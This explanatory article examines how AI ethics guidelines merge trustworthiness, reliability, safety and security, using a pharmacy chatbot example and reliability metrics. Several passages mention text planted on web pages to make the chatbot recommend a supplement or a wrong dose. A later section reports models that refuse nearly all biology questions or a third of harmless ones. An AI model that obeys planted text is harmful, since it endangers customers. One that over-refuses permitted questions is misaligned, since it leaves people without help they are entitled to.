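# Trustworthiness, reliability, safety and security as one value in AI ethics

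## What do trust, reliability, safety and security mean, and who first joined them?

Many ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) treat trustworthiness, reliability, safety and security as a single value. Companies, governments and international bodies have written such guidelines since the late 2010s. A common argument for this value is that consumers will only take up AI products they trust. Reliability, safety and security are engineering terms with fairly settled technical definitions, whereas trust is an attitude that people have, mostly towards one another. Computer engineers had nonetheless put them all under one heading decades before anyone wrote principles for AI, and they had thought quite hard about where trust fits in.

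### Four words and a medicines chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about medicines. The company that developed the chatbot and put it on the market is its provider, and the pharmacy chain, which uses it in its own service, is its deployer. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a headache and asks whether it's safe to take ibuprofen. It generally isn't, because taking both drugs raises the risk of bleeding. A good answer warns against the combination and refers the customer to a pharmacist for an alternative.

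Reliability means performing the intended function consistently, under stated conditions and for a stated time. The chatbot has to answer the warfarin question correctly today and next month, for the first customer and the five-hundredth. A claim that it is reliable for adults asking in English about over-the-counter painkillers doesn't cover other users, languages or drugs. Robustness, a related property, means continuing to work properly when inputs or conditions differ from the expected ones, for instance when the customer misspells both drugs.

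Safety means keeping the risk of harm to people, property and the environment acceptably low. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes it from reliability on the grounds that frequent harmless errors make a system less reliable without creating a hazard. A chatbot that keeps getting a pharmacy's opening hours wrong is a nuisance, but one wrong answer about warfarin could put someone in hospital.

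Security means resistance to deliberate attack, including theft of data and hostile control of the system. An attacker might steal the record of which customers asked about antidepressants, or get the chatbot to recommend a particular supplement by planting text on a web page it reads.

Trust concerns the customer rather than the chatbot. A person who trusts someone or something accepts a risk of harm because they expect it to do as they hope. *Never trust, always verify* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) uses a similar definition, in which the trusting party is willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control the other. This fits the customer well, since they can do little to check the chatbot's answer except ask someone else.

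Trustworthiness means deserving trust, so the chatbot can be trustworthy even if every customer ignores it. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) likewise treats trust as a response to a technology, and calls a technology trustworthy if it has properties that justify that response. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) adopts "trustworthy" as the stronger term because people also trust some systems that don't deserve it.

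Reliance is a way of acting. Someone relies on the chatbot by acting on the expectation that it will work, with or without any attitude of trust. At two in the morning, with the pharmacy shut, a customer may follow its advice with no great confidence in it. As Toreini and colleagues observe, people who don't fully trust a technology may still use it if they feel they have no alternative, so a count of users is weak evidence of trust. (Philosophers dispute whether a machine is even the kind of thing one can trust, as opposed to rely on.)

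### How engineers came to join them

In 1980, two professional groups concerned with fault-tolerant computers, which keep working when a part breaks, formed a joint committee on terminology. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) reports that this was followed by a synthesis in 1985 and a book in 1992. The general concept was dependability, which included reliability and safety. The 1992 book added security as an attribute, and added deliberate, malicious faults to the accidental ones that these engineers had mostly studied. On this evidence, they were the first to join the four ideas. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) starts its history of trustworthy AI with two later documents.

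One of those documents is the US National Research Council's *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999). Two defence bodies, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Security Agency, had asked for a research agenda on networked information systems such as the telephone network and the internet. The committee called such a system trustworthy if it does what people expect, and nothing else, despite environmental disruption, mistakes by users and operators, and hostile attacks. Trustworthiness in this sense covers correctness, reliability, security, privacy, safety and survivability. The committee chose the word because each existing technical term belonged to a professional community with its own priorities, and it wanted engineers to stop improving one dimension in ways that weakened another. For example, denying everyone access to a system protects its secrets but makes it useless,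 and running copies of a component on several machines improves reliability but gives an attacker more places to try.

The committee's concept covered people's beliefs as well as a system's properties. It wrote that a trustworthy system must behave as expected and must also reinforce the belief that it will continue to do so. The committee knew that such beliefs can be unreliable, since it also remarked that newspapers and interested organisations shape perceptions of trustworthiness. Its account of the market also suggests that buyers' perceptions are an unreliable guide. Producers had responded best on dimensions that buyers can easily evaluate, such as reliability, and less well on security, where the exposure is hard to quantify or even describe. For example, a pharmacy customer would notice a chatbot that keeps crashing but would probably never notice one that leaks data.

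The other document is a memo that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, sent to the company's staff on 15 January 2002, telling them that "Trustworthy Computing" was now its highest priority. Gates defined it as computing "as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water services and telephony", and named availability, security and privacy as key aspects. He did not list physical safety, which is unsurprising for a company selling office software. He told staff to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features when they could not do both. The initiative also had four "pillars", which Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) gives as security, privacy, reliability and business practices; Wing calls the last of them business integrity.

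The memo added a commercial reason. Computer viruses had embarrassed the industry the year before, and Gates argued that great features "won't matter unless customers trust our software" and that flaws in one product could damage customers' view of the whole company. The memo's engineering measures (security reviews, training for every developer, safer default settings) would make the software more trustworthy, but the stated aim was to win and keep customers' trust. *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002), a guide to judging the company's progress published the following week, replied that trust "has to be earned".

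### The 2004 taxonomy

Avižienis and colleagues set out to define the whole vocabulary in one place. Dependability, in their scheme, has five attributes:

- availability, or readiness for correct service
- reliability, or continuity of correct service
- safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment
- integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system
- maintainability, the ability to undergo repairs and modifications

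Security combines integrity and availability, with "improper" now meaning "unauthorised", and adds confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure. It therefore overlaps with dependability, whereas in 1992 it was one of several items under it. The taxonomy reserves "catastrophic" for harm far out of proportion to the benefit of the service, so a chatbot whose advice regularly gave customers mild stomach pain might count as safe by that definition, though hardly by the ordinary one.

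These attributes belong together because the same causal chain threatens them all. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. Suppose the chatbot looks up doses in a table, and somebody has typed 50 instead of 5 for a children's medicine. The wrong entry is a fault, and it lies dormant until a parent asks about that medicine. The chatbot then copies 50 into its draft answer, which is an error. If a second check against the official leaflet blocks the draft, the chain stops there. If the number reaches the parent's screen, the service has failed. If the parent's reminder app then uses the number, the chatbot's failure becomes a fault for the app, and the chain starts again.

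The taxonomy describes an attack the same way, as a malicious fault from outside. To do damage, the attack usually needs a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets it in. The person who plants text for the chatbot to read succeeds only because the chatbot treats text from web pages as instructions. Engineers who trace such chains of faults can use much the same tools against typing mistakes and intruders, which is the best practical argument for handling reliability, safety and security together.

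A fault can stay dormant for a very long time. Zhao recounts a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each surface, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing a single fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2. The number of bugs a provider has fixed is therefore a rather poor measure of how reliable its product is.

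Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", and trust as accepted dependence. One system trusts another to the extent that it makes no provision for the other's failures. Its acceptance may be explicit, unthinking, or unwilling because it has no other option. This notion is broader than trust as an attitude, and includes the customer at two in the morning who merely relies on the chatbot. It also makes trust very easy to produce. The pharmacy chain could increase it by removing the pharmacist's telephone number from the website, since customers would then have one less alternative to the chatbot.

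The word "justifiably" rules that out, because it makes dependability depend on the grounds for trust, and more trust doesn't supply those grounds. For Avižienis and colleagues, the grounds are reasons to think that the specification, the document stating what the system must do, is adequate and that the system is likely to meet it. Their second definition of dependability doesn't mention trust and is the ability to avoid failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". They judge dependability and the trustworthiness of the 1999 report to be essentially equivalent in their goals. Both schemes treat reliability and safety as parts of the broader property, whether it is called dependability or trustworthiness, so an engineer from either tradition would find it odd to list trustworthiness beside reliability as a separate item.

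They acknowledged that the justification has limits, since specifications probably contain faults themselves. For some attributes, such as safety when designers have made accidental mistakes or security against intentional faults, engineers considered numerical evaluation unfeasible or its results meaningless because it had no accepted basis in probability theory. Assessors therefore graded a system partly by the methods its builders had used to develop it.

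### When the system has learned its behaviour from data

A chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great many examples to produce text, poses problems for both parts of that justification.

The first question is whether the system meets its specification. In formal verification, engineers prove that a program M has a property P for every possible input, written M ⊨ P. For learned models, Wing proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for data, including data the model has not yet processed. The property should hold for the questions customers will actually ask, rather than for all conceivable data, so somebody has to describe those questions in advance, including next winter's. Wing notes that this can be circular, because the description may well rest on the same assumptions used to build the model. She suggests checking the description with separate statistical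 methods, or starting with one small enough to inspect by hand and refining it.

The specification is the harder part. Traditional engineers could link a failure to a breach of a written requirement, but for language models, according to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), "no such explicit specification exists" and what counts as failure varies between applications and stakeholders. For the medicines chatbot, the official leaflet settles the maximum dose of ibuprofen, but not whether the chatbot should have asked about kidney disease before answering or how worried the answer should sound. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) argues that the lack of specifications prevents thorough bug-catching before release, and that this is perhaps why people now call these bugs "hallucinations".

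The problem is not entirely new. The National Research Council had already called it unrealistic to assume that designers know what "correct" means before and during development. Some of the gap also looks like neglect. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) attributes a widespread abandonment of requirements engineering, which means writing down what a system must do, to the belief that machine learning is an entirely new form of software engineering. For physical systems that contain learned components, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) finds safety requirements scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and experts' heads. Developers can collect many of these. The pharmacy chain, for example, could write down that the chatbot must ask a child's weight before giving a dose, and test for that. No such list will be complete, but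 testers can still check a system against a partial one.

For the rest, the grounds for trust have to be statistical. In the simplest case, with fixed software that always gives the same answer to the same question, Zhao writes the chance of a dangerous failure on the next question as a sum over all possible questions x:

probability of dangerous failure = Σ P(x) × O(x)

P(x) is how often customers ask x, and O(x) is 1 if the answer is a dangerous failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the chatbot gets every question about blood thinners and painkillers dangerously wrong and everything else right. If 20 questions in 1,000 are of that kind, the probability of a dangerous failure is 2%. If the chain also offers the same chatbot through a clinic for patients on blood thinners, where 200 questions in 1,000 are of that kind, the probability there is 20%. Zhao therefore holds that reliability belongs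 to a system together with its users, and that a score on a public benchmark, a standard set of test questions, is not enough to establish it.

Real language models break the simplifying assumptions. The same question can produce different answers, earlier turns of a conversation affect later ones, and the people or models that judge the answers make mistakes, so O(x) is uncertain. Zhao still keeps the old meaning of reliability but asks for narrower claims that name the users, the conditions, the version of the system and the remaining uncertainty. When the provider changes the model, or the pharmacy chain starts serving a different group of customers, the earlier evidence may no longer apply and someone has to test the system again.

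## How do AI guidelines combine the four?

Engineers in the dependability tradition treated reliability as a part of trustworthiness, but *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) lists the two side by side. It reviews 200 AI guidelines from 37 countries and sorts their contents into 17 principles, one of which is "Reliability/Safety/Security/Trustworthiness". This principle appears in 78% of the documents, though the way the review coded them weakens the figure as evidence that guidelines treat the four as a single value.

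### How the reviewers arrived at 78%

Most of the documents came from two public collections, one of them run by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, and the rest came from web searches. They include government policies, company codes, declarations by campaign groups and one text from the Vatican. Ten researchers divided them up and recorded who had issued each document, where and when, which principles it listed, and the words it used to define or defend each one. They counted any value, goal, commitment or right endorsed in a guideline as a principle. To focus the search, the team had drawn up a list of principles from earlier reviews, which included "Reliability" but not safety, security or trustworthiness.

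In the second phase, the team merged principles that seemed to express similar ideas and lengthened the category's name to match. One member then went through all 200 documents again so that the same person had applied the categories throughout. To define each category, the team counted recurring phrases in the guidelines' own descriptions. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that defining the categories was subjective.

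Their definition requires AI technologies to be reliable, meaning that someone can verify that their use is safe and robust, "promoting user trust and better acceptance of AI technologies". This is rather loose by engineering standards because it leaves out consistent performance over time. The definition also omits security, although the label includes it, so the wording doesn't obviously cover a medicines chatbot that gives sound advice but leaks its customers' records. Trustworthiness is replaced by user trust, which the definition treats as a benefit of the other qualities.

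So the four-part value is partly the reviewers' construction. The 78% is the share of guidelines that contain at least one of these related ideas, so a guideline that asks only for reliability counts towards it, and presumably so does one that asks only for security. The reviewers did not count how many guidelines treat all four as one value, and that number is probably a good deal smaller.

Private companies cite the combined value more than any other principle, in 42 of their 48 documents (87.5%). Governments most often cite transparency (89.5%) and civil society groups fairness (88.2%). Company documents make up 24% of the sample. For all other issuers together, the share citing the combined value works out at about 75%, so companies favour it by a fairly modest margin.

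The counts don't explain why companies favour the combined value. Customer acceptance is an obvious possible reason, given how the definition ends and what Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff in 2002. In a separate keyword count that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, safety is among the five most prominent themes in companies' documents, but companies mention security much less than other institutions do. If the same is true of the 200 guidelines, companies' preference for the combined value has little to do with security, and the merged category would obscure that. This would fit the National Research Council's older observation that producers respond best on the qualities buyers can easily judge.

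The sample is also getting old. Nearly two thirds of the documents date from 2017 to 2019, before chatbots built on large language models reached the general public. Almost all the documents in the sample are non-binding, and only 2% offer practical tools for doing what they recommend.

### The same words, sorted three ways

Other reviewers have read many of the same guidelines and grouped the words differently. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 84 documents and found eleven principles. They placed safety and security under non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm, along with words such as "protection", "precaution" and "prevention". Trust is a separate principle, which includes calls for trustworthy technology and developers. They list reliability, which has no category of its own, among the things that guidelines recommend for building trust,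 along with education, accountability and monitoring.

In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues compared 36 prominent documents and found eight themes, including safety and security but not trust. They distinguish safety from security much as engineers do. Safety concerns a system's proper functioning and the avoidance of unintended harm, while security concerns threats from outside.

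| | Corrêa and colleagues | Jobin and colleagues | Fjeld and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 200 | 84 | 36 |
| Reliability | combined value | no category; a way to build trust | part of what safety requires |
| Safety | combined value | non-maleficence | safety and security |
| Security | combined value | non-maleficence | safety and security |
| Trustworthiness | combined value | trust | no theme |
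| Users' trust | a benefit of the combined value | trust | no theme |
| Share of documents | 78% | non-maleficence 71%, trust 33% | 81% |

Suppose the pharmacy chain's code of ethics for its chatbot contains one relevant sentence, a promise to protect customers' prescription records from hackers. Fjeld's team would probably file it under safety and security, and Jobin's under non-maleficence or privacy. Corrêa's team could count it towards a principle whose name includes reliability and trustworthiness, although the chain hasn't promised that the chatbot's answers will be right. Ceweb.br's Brazilian survey *Mapping principles of artificial intelligence* pairs reliability with safety and pairs security with privacy, so the sentence would go under "Privacy & Security".

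None of these schemes is wrong, but the percentages depend heavily on which one a reviewer uses. Widening a category can raise the share of documents it covers but cannot lower it. Jobin and colleagues found non-maleficence in 60 of 84 documents and trust in 28. If they had merged the two, the new category would have covered between 60 and 84 documents (71% to 100%), depending on the overlap.

Their reading also suggests that there is less agreement on "safety" than there appears to be. In guidelines that told developers to avoid harm, "harm" mostly meant discrimination, violations of privacy or bodily injury, and in a few it meant loss of trust, loss of skills or damage to infrastructure. The Corrêa review has separate principles for fairness and privacy, so a guideline that warns against harmful discrimination might count towards safety in one review and fairness in the other.

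### Whose trust, and in whom?

The reviews count how often trust comes up in guidelines, but give less detail on what it means there. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, combined the samples of five earlier overviews, added some newer documents and removed duplicates, which left roughly 100 guidelines. She then read them for their statements about trust.

AI guidelines differ on who should be able to trust AI. Many name the general public or society as a whole. Companies and business associations tend to write about clients, consumers, customers and users, though other organisations do too. Citizens and employees appear only occasionally, and guidelines for health care add doctors and other practitioners. In the pharmacy case, these groups have quite different things to lose. A customer risks a bleed and a pharmacist risks spending the morning correcting the chatbot's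 mistakes, while most of the public will never use it.

The guidelines disagree just as much about who or what should be trusted. The Asilomar AI Principles, a widely signed list from 2017, refer to trust among AI researchers and developers. Other texts refer to trust in developers and designers, or in machines and robots. Reinhardt objects that the guidelines lump together trust between people, trust in institutions and trust in technology. A person may have one without the others, as when a longtime pharmacy customer trusts the chain completely but hardly trusts its chatbot.

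On one matter there is near agreement. Most guidelines that discuss trust treat it as a means, usually to getting people to use AI. The Australian government's 2019 discussion paper on AI ethics, which Reinhardt quotes, lists what AI could do for well-being, the economy and the environment, and then says that to achieve these benefits "it will be important for citizens to have trust in the AI applications". The verbs in the guidelines fit this attitude. Organisations are to build, foster, gain, increase and maintain trust. Hardly any guideline mentions that people can withdraw it, and only a few warn against trusting AI too much. (Whether trust is a sensible thing to aim at is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

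Her most serious charge is that "trustworthiness" risks becoming an "umbrella term" for everything good and a "buzzword" that nobody can apply. Guidelines connect it with reliability, robustness, safety and security, but also with transparency, explainability, accountability, fairness, privacy, human oversight, autonomy and obedience to the law. One links it to economic growth and women's economic empowerment. No single principle is tied to it in all of the guidelines.

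The values that guidelines list can conflict, as when transparency about a person's data would violate that person's privacy, and the guidelines rarely specify which should take priority. Developers can then follow whichever parts of the list suit them and still call the product trustworthy, and users can't tell which parts they chose. Although the lists are long, guidelines seldom mention who developed a system or what data it was trained on, which a cautious customer might ask about first.

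The charge of vagueness is fairer against the guidelines as a group than against each one. A guideline with a short, fixed list of requirements isn't vague just because another has a different list. The 1999 report on networked systems also used "trustworthy" as an umbrella term, and engineers could work with it because everything it covered concerned how a system behaves under disruption, error and attack. Many AI guidelines have extended the word to a system's effects on the economy and the environment. These effects may matter a great deal, but running a data centre on wind power, for example, gives a customer no more reason to believe a system's answer about ibuprofen.

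### One item on the list, or the name of the list

The most influential official texts combine the four in different ways. In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). G20 leaders endorsed principles drawn from it a month later. The *Recommendation* contains five principles for the "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". Under the fourth, "robustness, security and safety", AI systems should have all three qualities "throughout their entire lifecycle", so that they function appropriately and pose no unreasonable risks in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions.

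This principle joins three closely related properties. It doesn't name reliability, but its requirement that systems function appropriately under a list of conditions comes close. Trustworthiness refers to the whole set of five principles, which also covers fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, and the OECD asks governments to consider the five together. A pharmacy chatbot that never failed or leaked data would still fall short of trustworthiness if customers weren't told they were talking to a machine.

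Even a single organisation, the OECD, has had trouble deciding what this principle covers. When it revised the principle in May 2024, it extended the sentence on unreasonable safety risks to include security risks. The revised principle also asks for ways to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm, and, where technically feasible, for ways to protect the integrity of information without harming freedom of expression. This makes false information partly a matter of safety, whereas Corrêa's team gives truthfulness its own category. The revision also moved risk management to accountability, although the summary at the head of the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* still says that risks should be continually assessed and managed.

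The preamble gives the commercial reasoning, describing the trustworthiness of AI systems as "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI" and expressing the hope that firms will compete on trustworthiness.

The European Union's version appeared six weeks before the OECD's. An expert group appointed by the European Commission had published a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. According to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, an ethical approach would "generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI". In the final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and has to meet seven requirements:

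- people can oversee the system and still make their own decisions
- it has "technical robustness and safety"
- it respects privacy and handles data properly
- it is open about how it works and what it can't do
- it treats different groups of people fairly
- it takes account of its effects on society and the environment
- somebody answers for its results

The second requirement is the nearest thing in these texts to the combined value. It asks for systems that are resilient, secure, safe, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong. The stated reason is the prevention of unintentional harm, and consumer trust does not come into it. So the expert group did join reliability, safety and security, for roughly the reason that the dependability engineers had. It put trustworthiness one level up, as the name for meeting all seven requirements. (The group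 also wrote a checklist for developers, which belongs with the discussion of development practice.)

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, uses "trustworthy" in the same way but separates the parts. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Such a system is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
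- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST lists reliability, safety and security separately and takes its definitions of the first two from international engineering standards. It treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, since a system that doesn't do its job can hardly be trustworthy in other ways. Accountability and transparency affect all the rest. NIST warns that the characteristics can conflict and that improving one may weaken another. This answers part of Reinhardt's complaint, because the warning makes developers aware of the trade-off, though they still have to decide how much explainability to give up for accuracy.

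Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles, which the government published as a voluntary code in November 2019, don't include trustworthiness. One principle, "reliability and safety", is that systems should work reliably for their intended purpose. Security is in another, "privacy protection and security", and mainly concerns data. The Brazilian survey has the same split. Grouping security with privacy makes sense for the theft of prescription records, which breaches both. It fits badly when an attacker plants text on a web page to make a chatbot recommend the wrong dose, because that could put someone in hospital without exposing anyone's data.

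In the OECD, EU and NIST texts, "trustworthy" describes a whole set of properties. A system is trustworthy by being reliable, safe and secure, among other things, and trustworthiness is not a separate property in the set. In the four-part label from the Corrêa review, trustworthiness is one of the four items, and it seems to add only the user's trust. Anyone who cites the official texts to support the four-part value is therefore using their term for the whole set as the name of one part.

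### "Safe, secure and trustworthy" since 2023

Governments did much the same in 2023, when they began to speak of "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". In July the White House announced *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which groups eight voluntary commitments by seven American AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, under three headings. Safety covers testing before release and sharing information about risks. Security covers protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Under trust, the companies promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, to publish their systems' abilities and limits, to research risks such as bias and threats to privacy, and to apply AI to society's greatest problems. Publishing a system's limits gives people better grounds for trusting it, but applying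 AI to problems such as climate change doesn't help them judge whether to believe a chatbot.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". On the same day the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published principles and a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI, to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI worldwide. The G7's draft from earlier that month, *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), asks developers to test for "robustness, safety and security" throughout a system's life so that it poses no unreasonable risks, and to make datasets, processes and decisions traceable. Both requests closely follow the OECD's 2019 wording. The draft is more specific about methods than the OECD text. It mentions red-teaming,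 in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and asks developers to watch for incidents and misuse after release.

The United Nations General Assembly took up the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in a March 2024 resolution on AI systems for sustainable development, which it adopted without a vote. The resolution describes such systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, privacy-preserving, responsible, respectful of human rights and international law, and oriented towards sustainable development. It does not cover military systems. Although "secure" is in the title, none of the listed qualities is about resisting attack. This is a clear example of the problem with umbrella terms that Reinhardt had described two years earlier.

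On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, the main legal text in the United States to use the phrase. The UN continued to use it. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems on its agenda and a first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. One of the seven working groups at the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi had a shorter form, "Safe and Trusted AI", as its title. The change from "trustworthy" matters because "trusted" describes people's attitude rather than the system.

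Some governments had meanwhile dropped "safety" from the names of the bodies that test advanced models. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. "Security" here means protecting the country and its people from criminals and hostile states. That is wider than the engineers' sense, since someone can use a secure model to plan a fraud without attacking the model. It is also narrower than safety, which includes harms that involve no attacker, such as the bad advice given to the warfarin customer.

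The American institute, which is part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", but the government told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, a list close to the British one. In December 2025 the international network of AI safety institutes also changed its name, to one that refers to measurement, evaluation and science. The change was far from universal. Japan, South Korea and Singapore had all set up institutes with "safety" in the name, and Australia announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after the British change.

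## Can a system have one of the four without the others?

Engineers have known for decades that a system can be reliable, safe or secure without being all three, and language models provide plenty of new examples. It therefore matters which of these words a guideline uses.

### Reliable but unsafe, and safe but unreliable

The Mars Polar Lander crashed although none of its parts failed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the case in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so their software shut down the engines while it was still above the ground.

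The legs and the software both met their requirements, so they were reliable in the engineering sense. Making either one more reliable would not have prevented the crash, because the mistake was in how the designers had fitted the two together.

The lander as a whole was arguably unreliable, since landing was its job. Leveson answers this objection with the example of a chemical plant that reliably makes chemicals while releasing toxic material into the surroundings. The plant's mission is to make chemicals, and sparing the neighbours is a constraint on how it may do so, so it can fulfil its mission while violating the constraint. Similarly, a medicines chatbot designed to quote the adult dose on the leaflet could do so every time, even when a parent asks about a three-year-old.

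A system can also be safe without being reliable. Engineers design some systems to fail into a safe state, so a train that stops whenever a sensor gives an odd reading may frustrate passengers but keep them safe. Operators who ignore the prescribed procedure are unreliable, but some have prevented accidents by doing so. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, by contrast, operators followed their training and an accident resulted. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

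Whether reliability is sufficient for safety depends on what the requirements include. If the designers had listed every safety constraint, a system that broke one would be unreliable by definition. In practice nobody manages to list them all, and the lander's designers did not know they had missed one. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI developers make a related mistake when they equate safety with a system doing what they intended. Her example is a self-driving car that has to get into the correct lane before a turn. The car could do this every time and still violate a separate safety requirement, which forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would make other drivers brake, accelerate or swerve sharply.

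The claim that a system can be safe without being reliable holds best where doing nothing is harmless. Leveson notes that in air traffic control and health care, safety is part of the mission. If the pharmacy's chatbot refuses every question about blood thinners, it will never give bad advice about them, but a customer who takes them and has a headache at two in the morning may take the ibuprofen anyway. Refusing is safe only if the chatbot also gives the customer a way to reach a pharmacist.

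Language models that are safe but unreliable usually refuse too often. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 mostly older models. Claude 3.5 scored highest at declining harmful requests, with 99.3 out of 100, but it also refused about a third of the harmless questions in a separate set of tests.

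### Secure but unsafe, and safe until attacked

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, give examples of a system that is secure but unsafe and one that is safe but insecure. A medical AI system may protect its data against every intruder and still be unsafe because it has learned a bias against some patients. A self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic until somebody takes control of it remotely. Similarly, the pharmacy could encrypt every record and block every intruder while its chatbot tells warfarin patients to take ibuprofen, or its chatbot could give excellent advice until someone tampers with the leaflets it consults.

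Researchers agree on cases like these but draw the line between safety and security in different places. Lin and colleagues go by intent, so safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack. Khlaaf goes by the direction of the harm, so safety work protects the surroundings from the system and security work protects the system from its surroundings. The two tests give different results when a user asks a chatbot how to poison a relative and gets a helpful answer. By the first test, this looks like a security problem because the user means harm. By the second, it is a safety problem because nobody has broken into the system and the harm runs outwards from it. Both tests are reasonable, and a company can exploit the ambiguity by assigning the case to a team that isn't reporting its results.

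### Measuring reliability when the answers vary

A pocket calculator gives the same answer every time, so testing a sum once shows whether it gets that sum right. A language model may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next, so testers have to ask it repeatedly and decide what to count.

Small failure rates add up quickly. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, needs 100 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that it gets them all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Similarly, if a chatbot answers correctly on 90% of tries and the tries are independent, the chance of eight correct answers in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

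Results are independent when one doesn't help predict the next, and the results of real systems rarely are. Suppose two chatbots are both right 90% of the time, but one has a 90% chance of being right on every question, while the other is always right on nine questions out of ten and always wrong on the tenth. If a tester picks a question at random and asks it eight times, the first chatbot gets all eight right 43% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The second is worse for a customer with the tenth question, who will get the wrong answer however often they ask, but its fault is much easier to find and fix.

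For a chain of steps, 37% may be too low because an agent can notice a mistake and go back. It may also be too high, because an agent that loses track of what it has already done will do worse at step 90 than at step 5. A rate measured on short tasks won't include this decline.

Testers use two scores for repeated tries. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Pass@k suits a mathematician whose computer checks every proof, since failed attempts do little harm. The pharmacy needs pass^k because each customer sees only one answer and usually can't check it.

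Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied both scores to 18 recent models, using questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four slight variations, with different names, order or images. For each group, four people tried the original question without a calculator or web search, and the researchers kept the group only if at least three answered correctly.

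Each model answered every question six times. Suppose a model got five of the six right on one question. Five of the 15 ways to choose four of those answers leave out the wrong one, so the model scores one in three for being right four times running. It scores 100% for being right at least once in four tries. Multiplying the first score across the four questions in a group gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

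The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. They got at least one answer right in every group, but got all 16 right in only 86% of groups on average. The drop from the single-try rate is much steeper for lower-ranked models. The last column of the table raises the single-try rate to the 16th power, which gives the share of groups expected to be all correct if the tries were independent.

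| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

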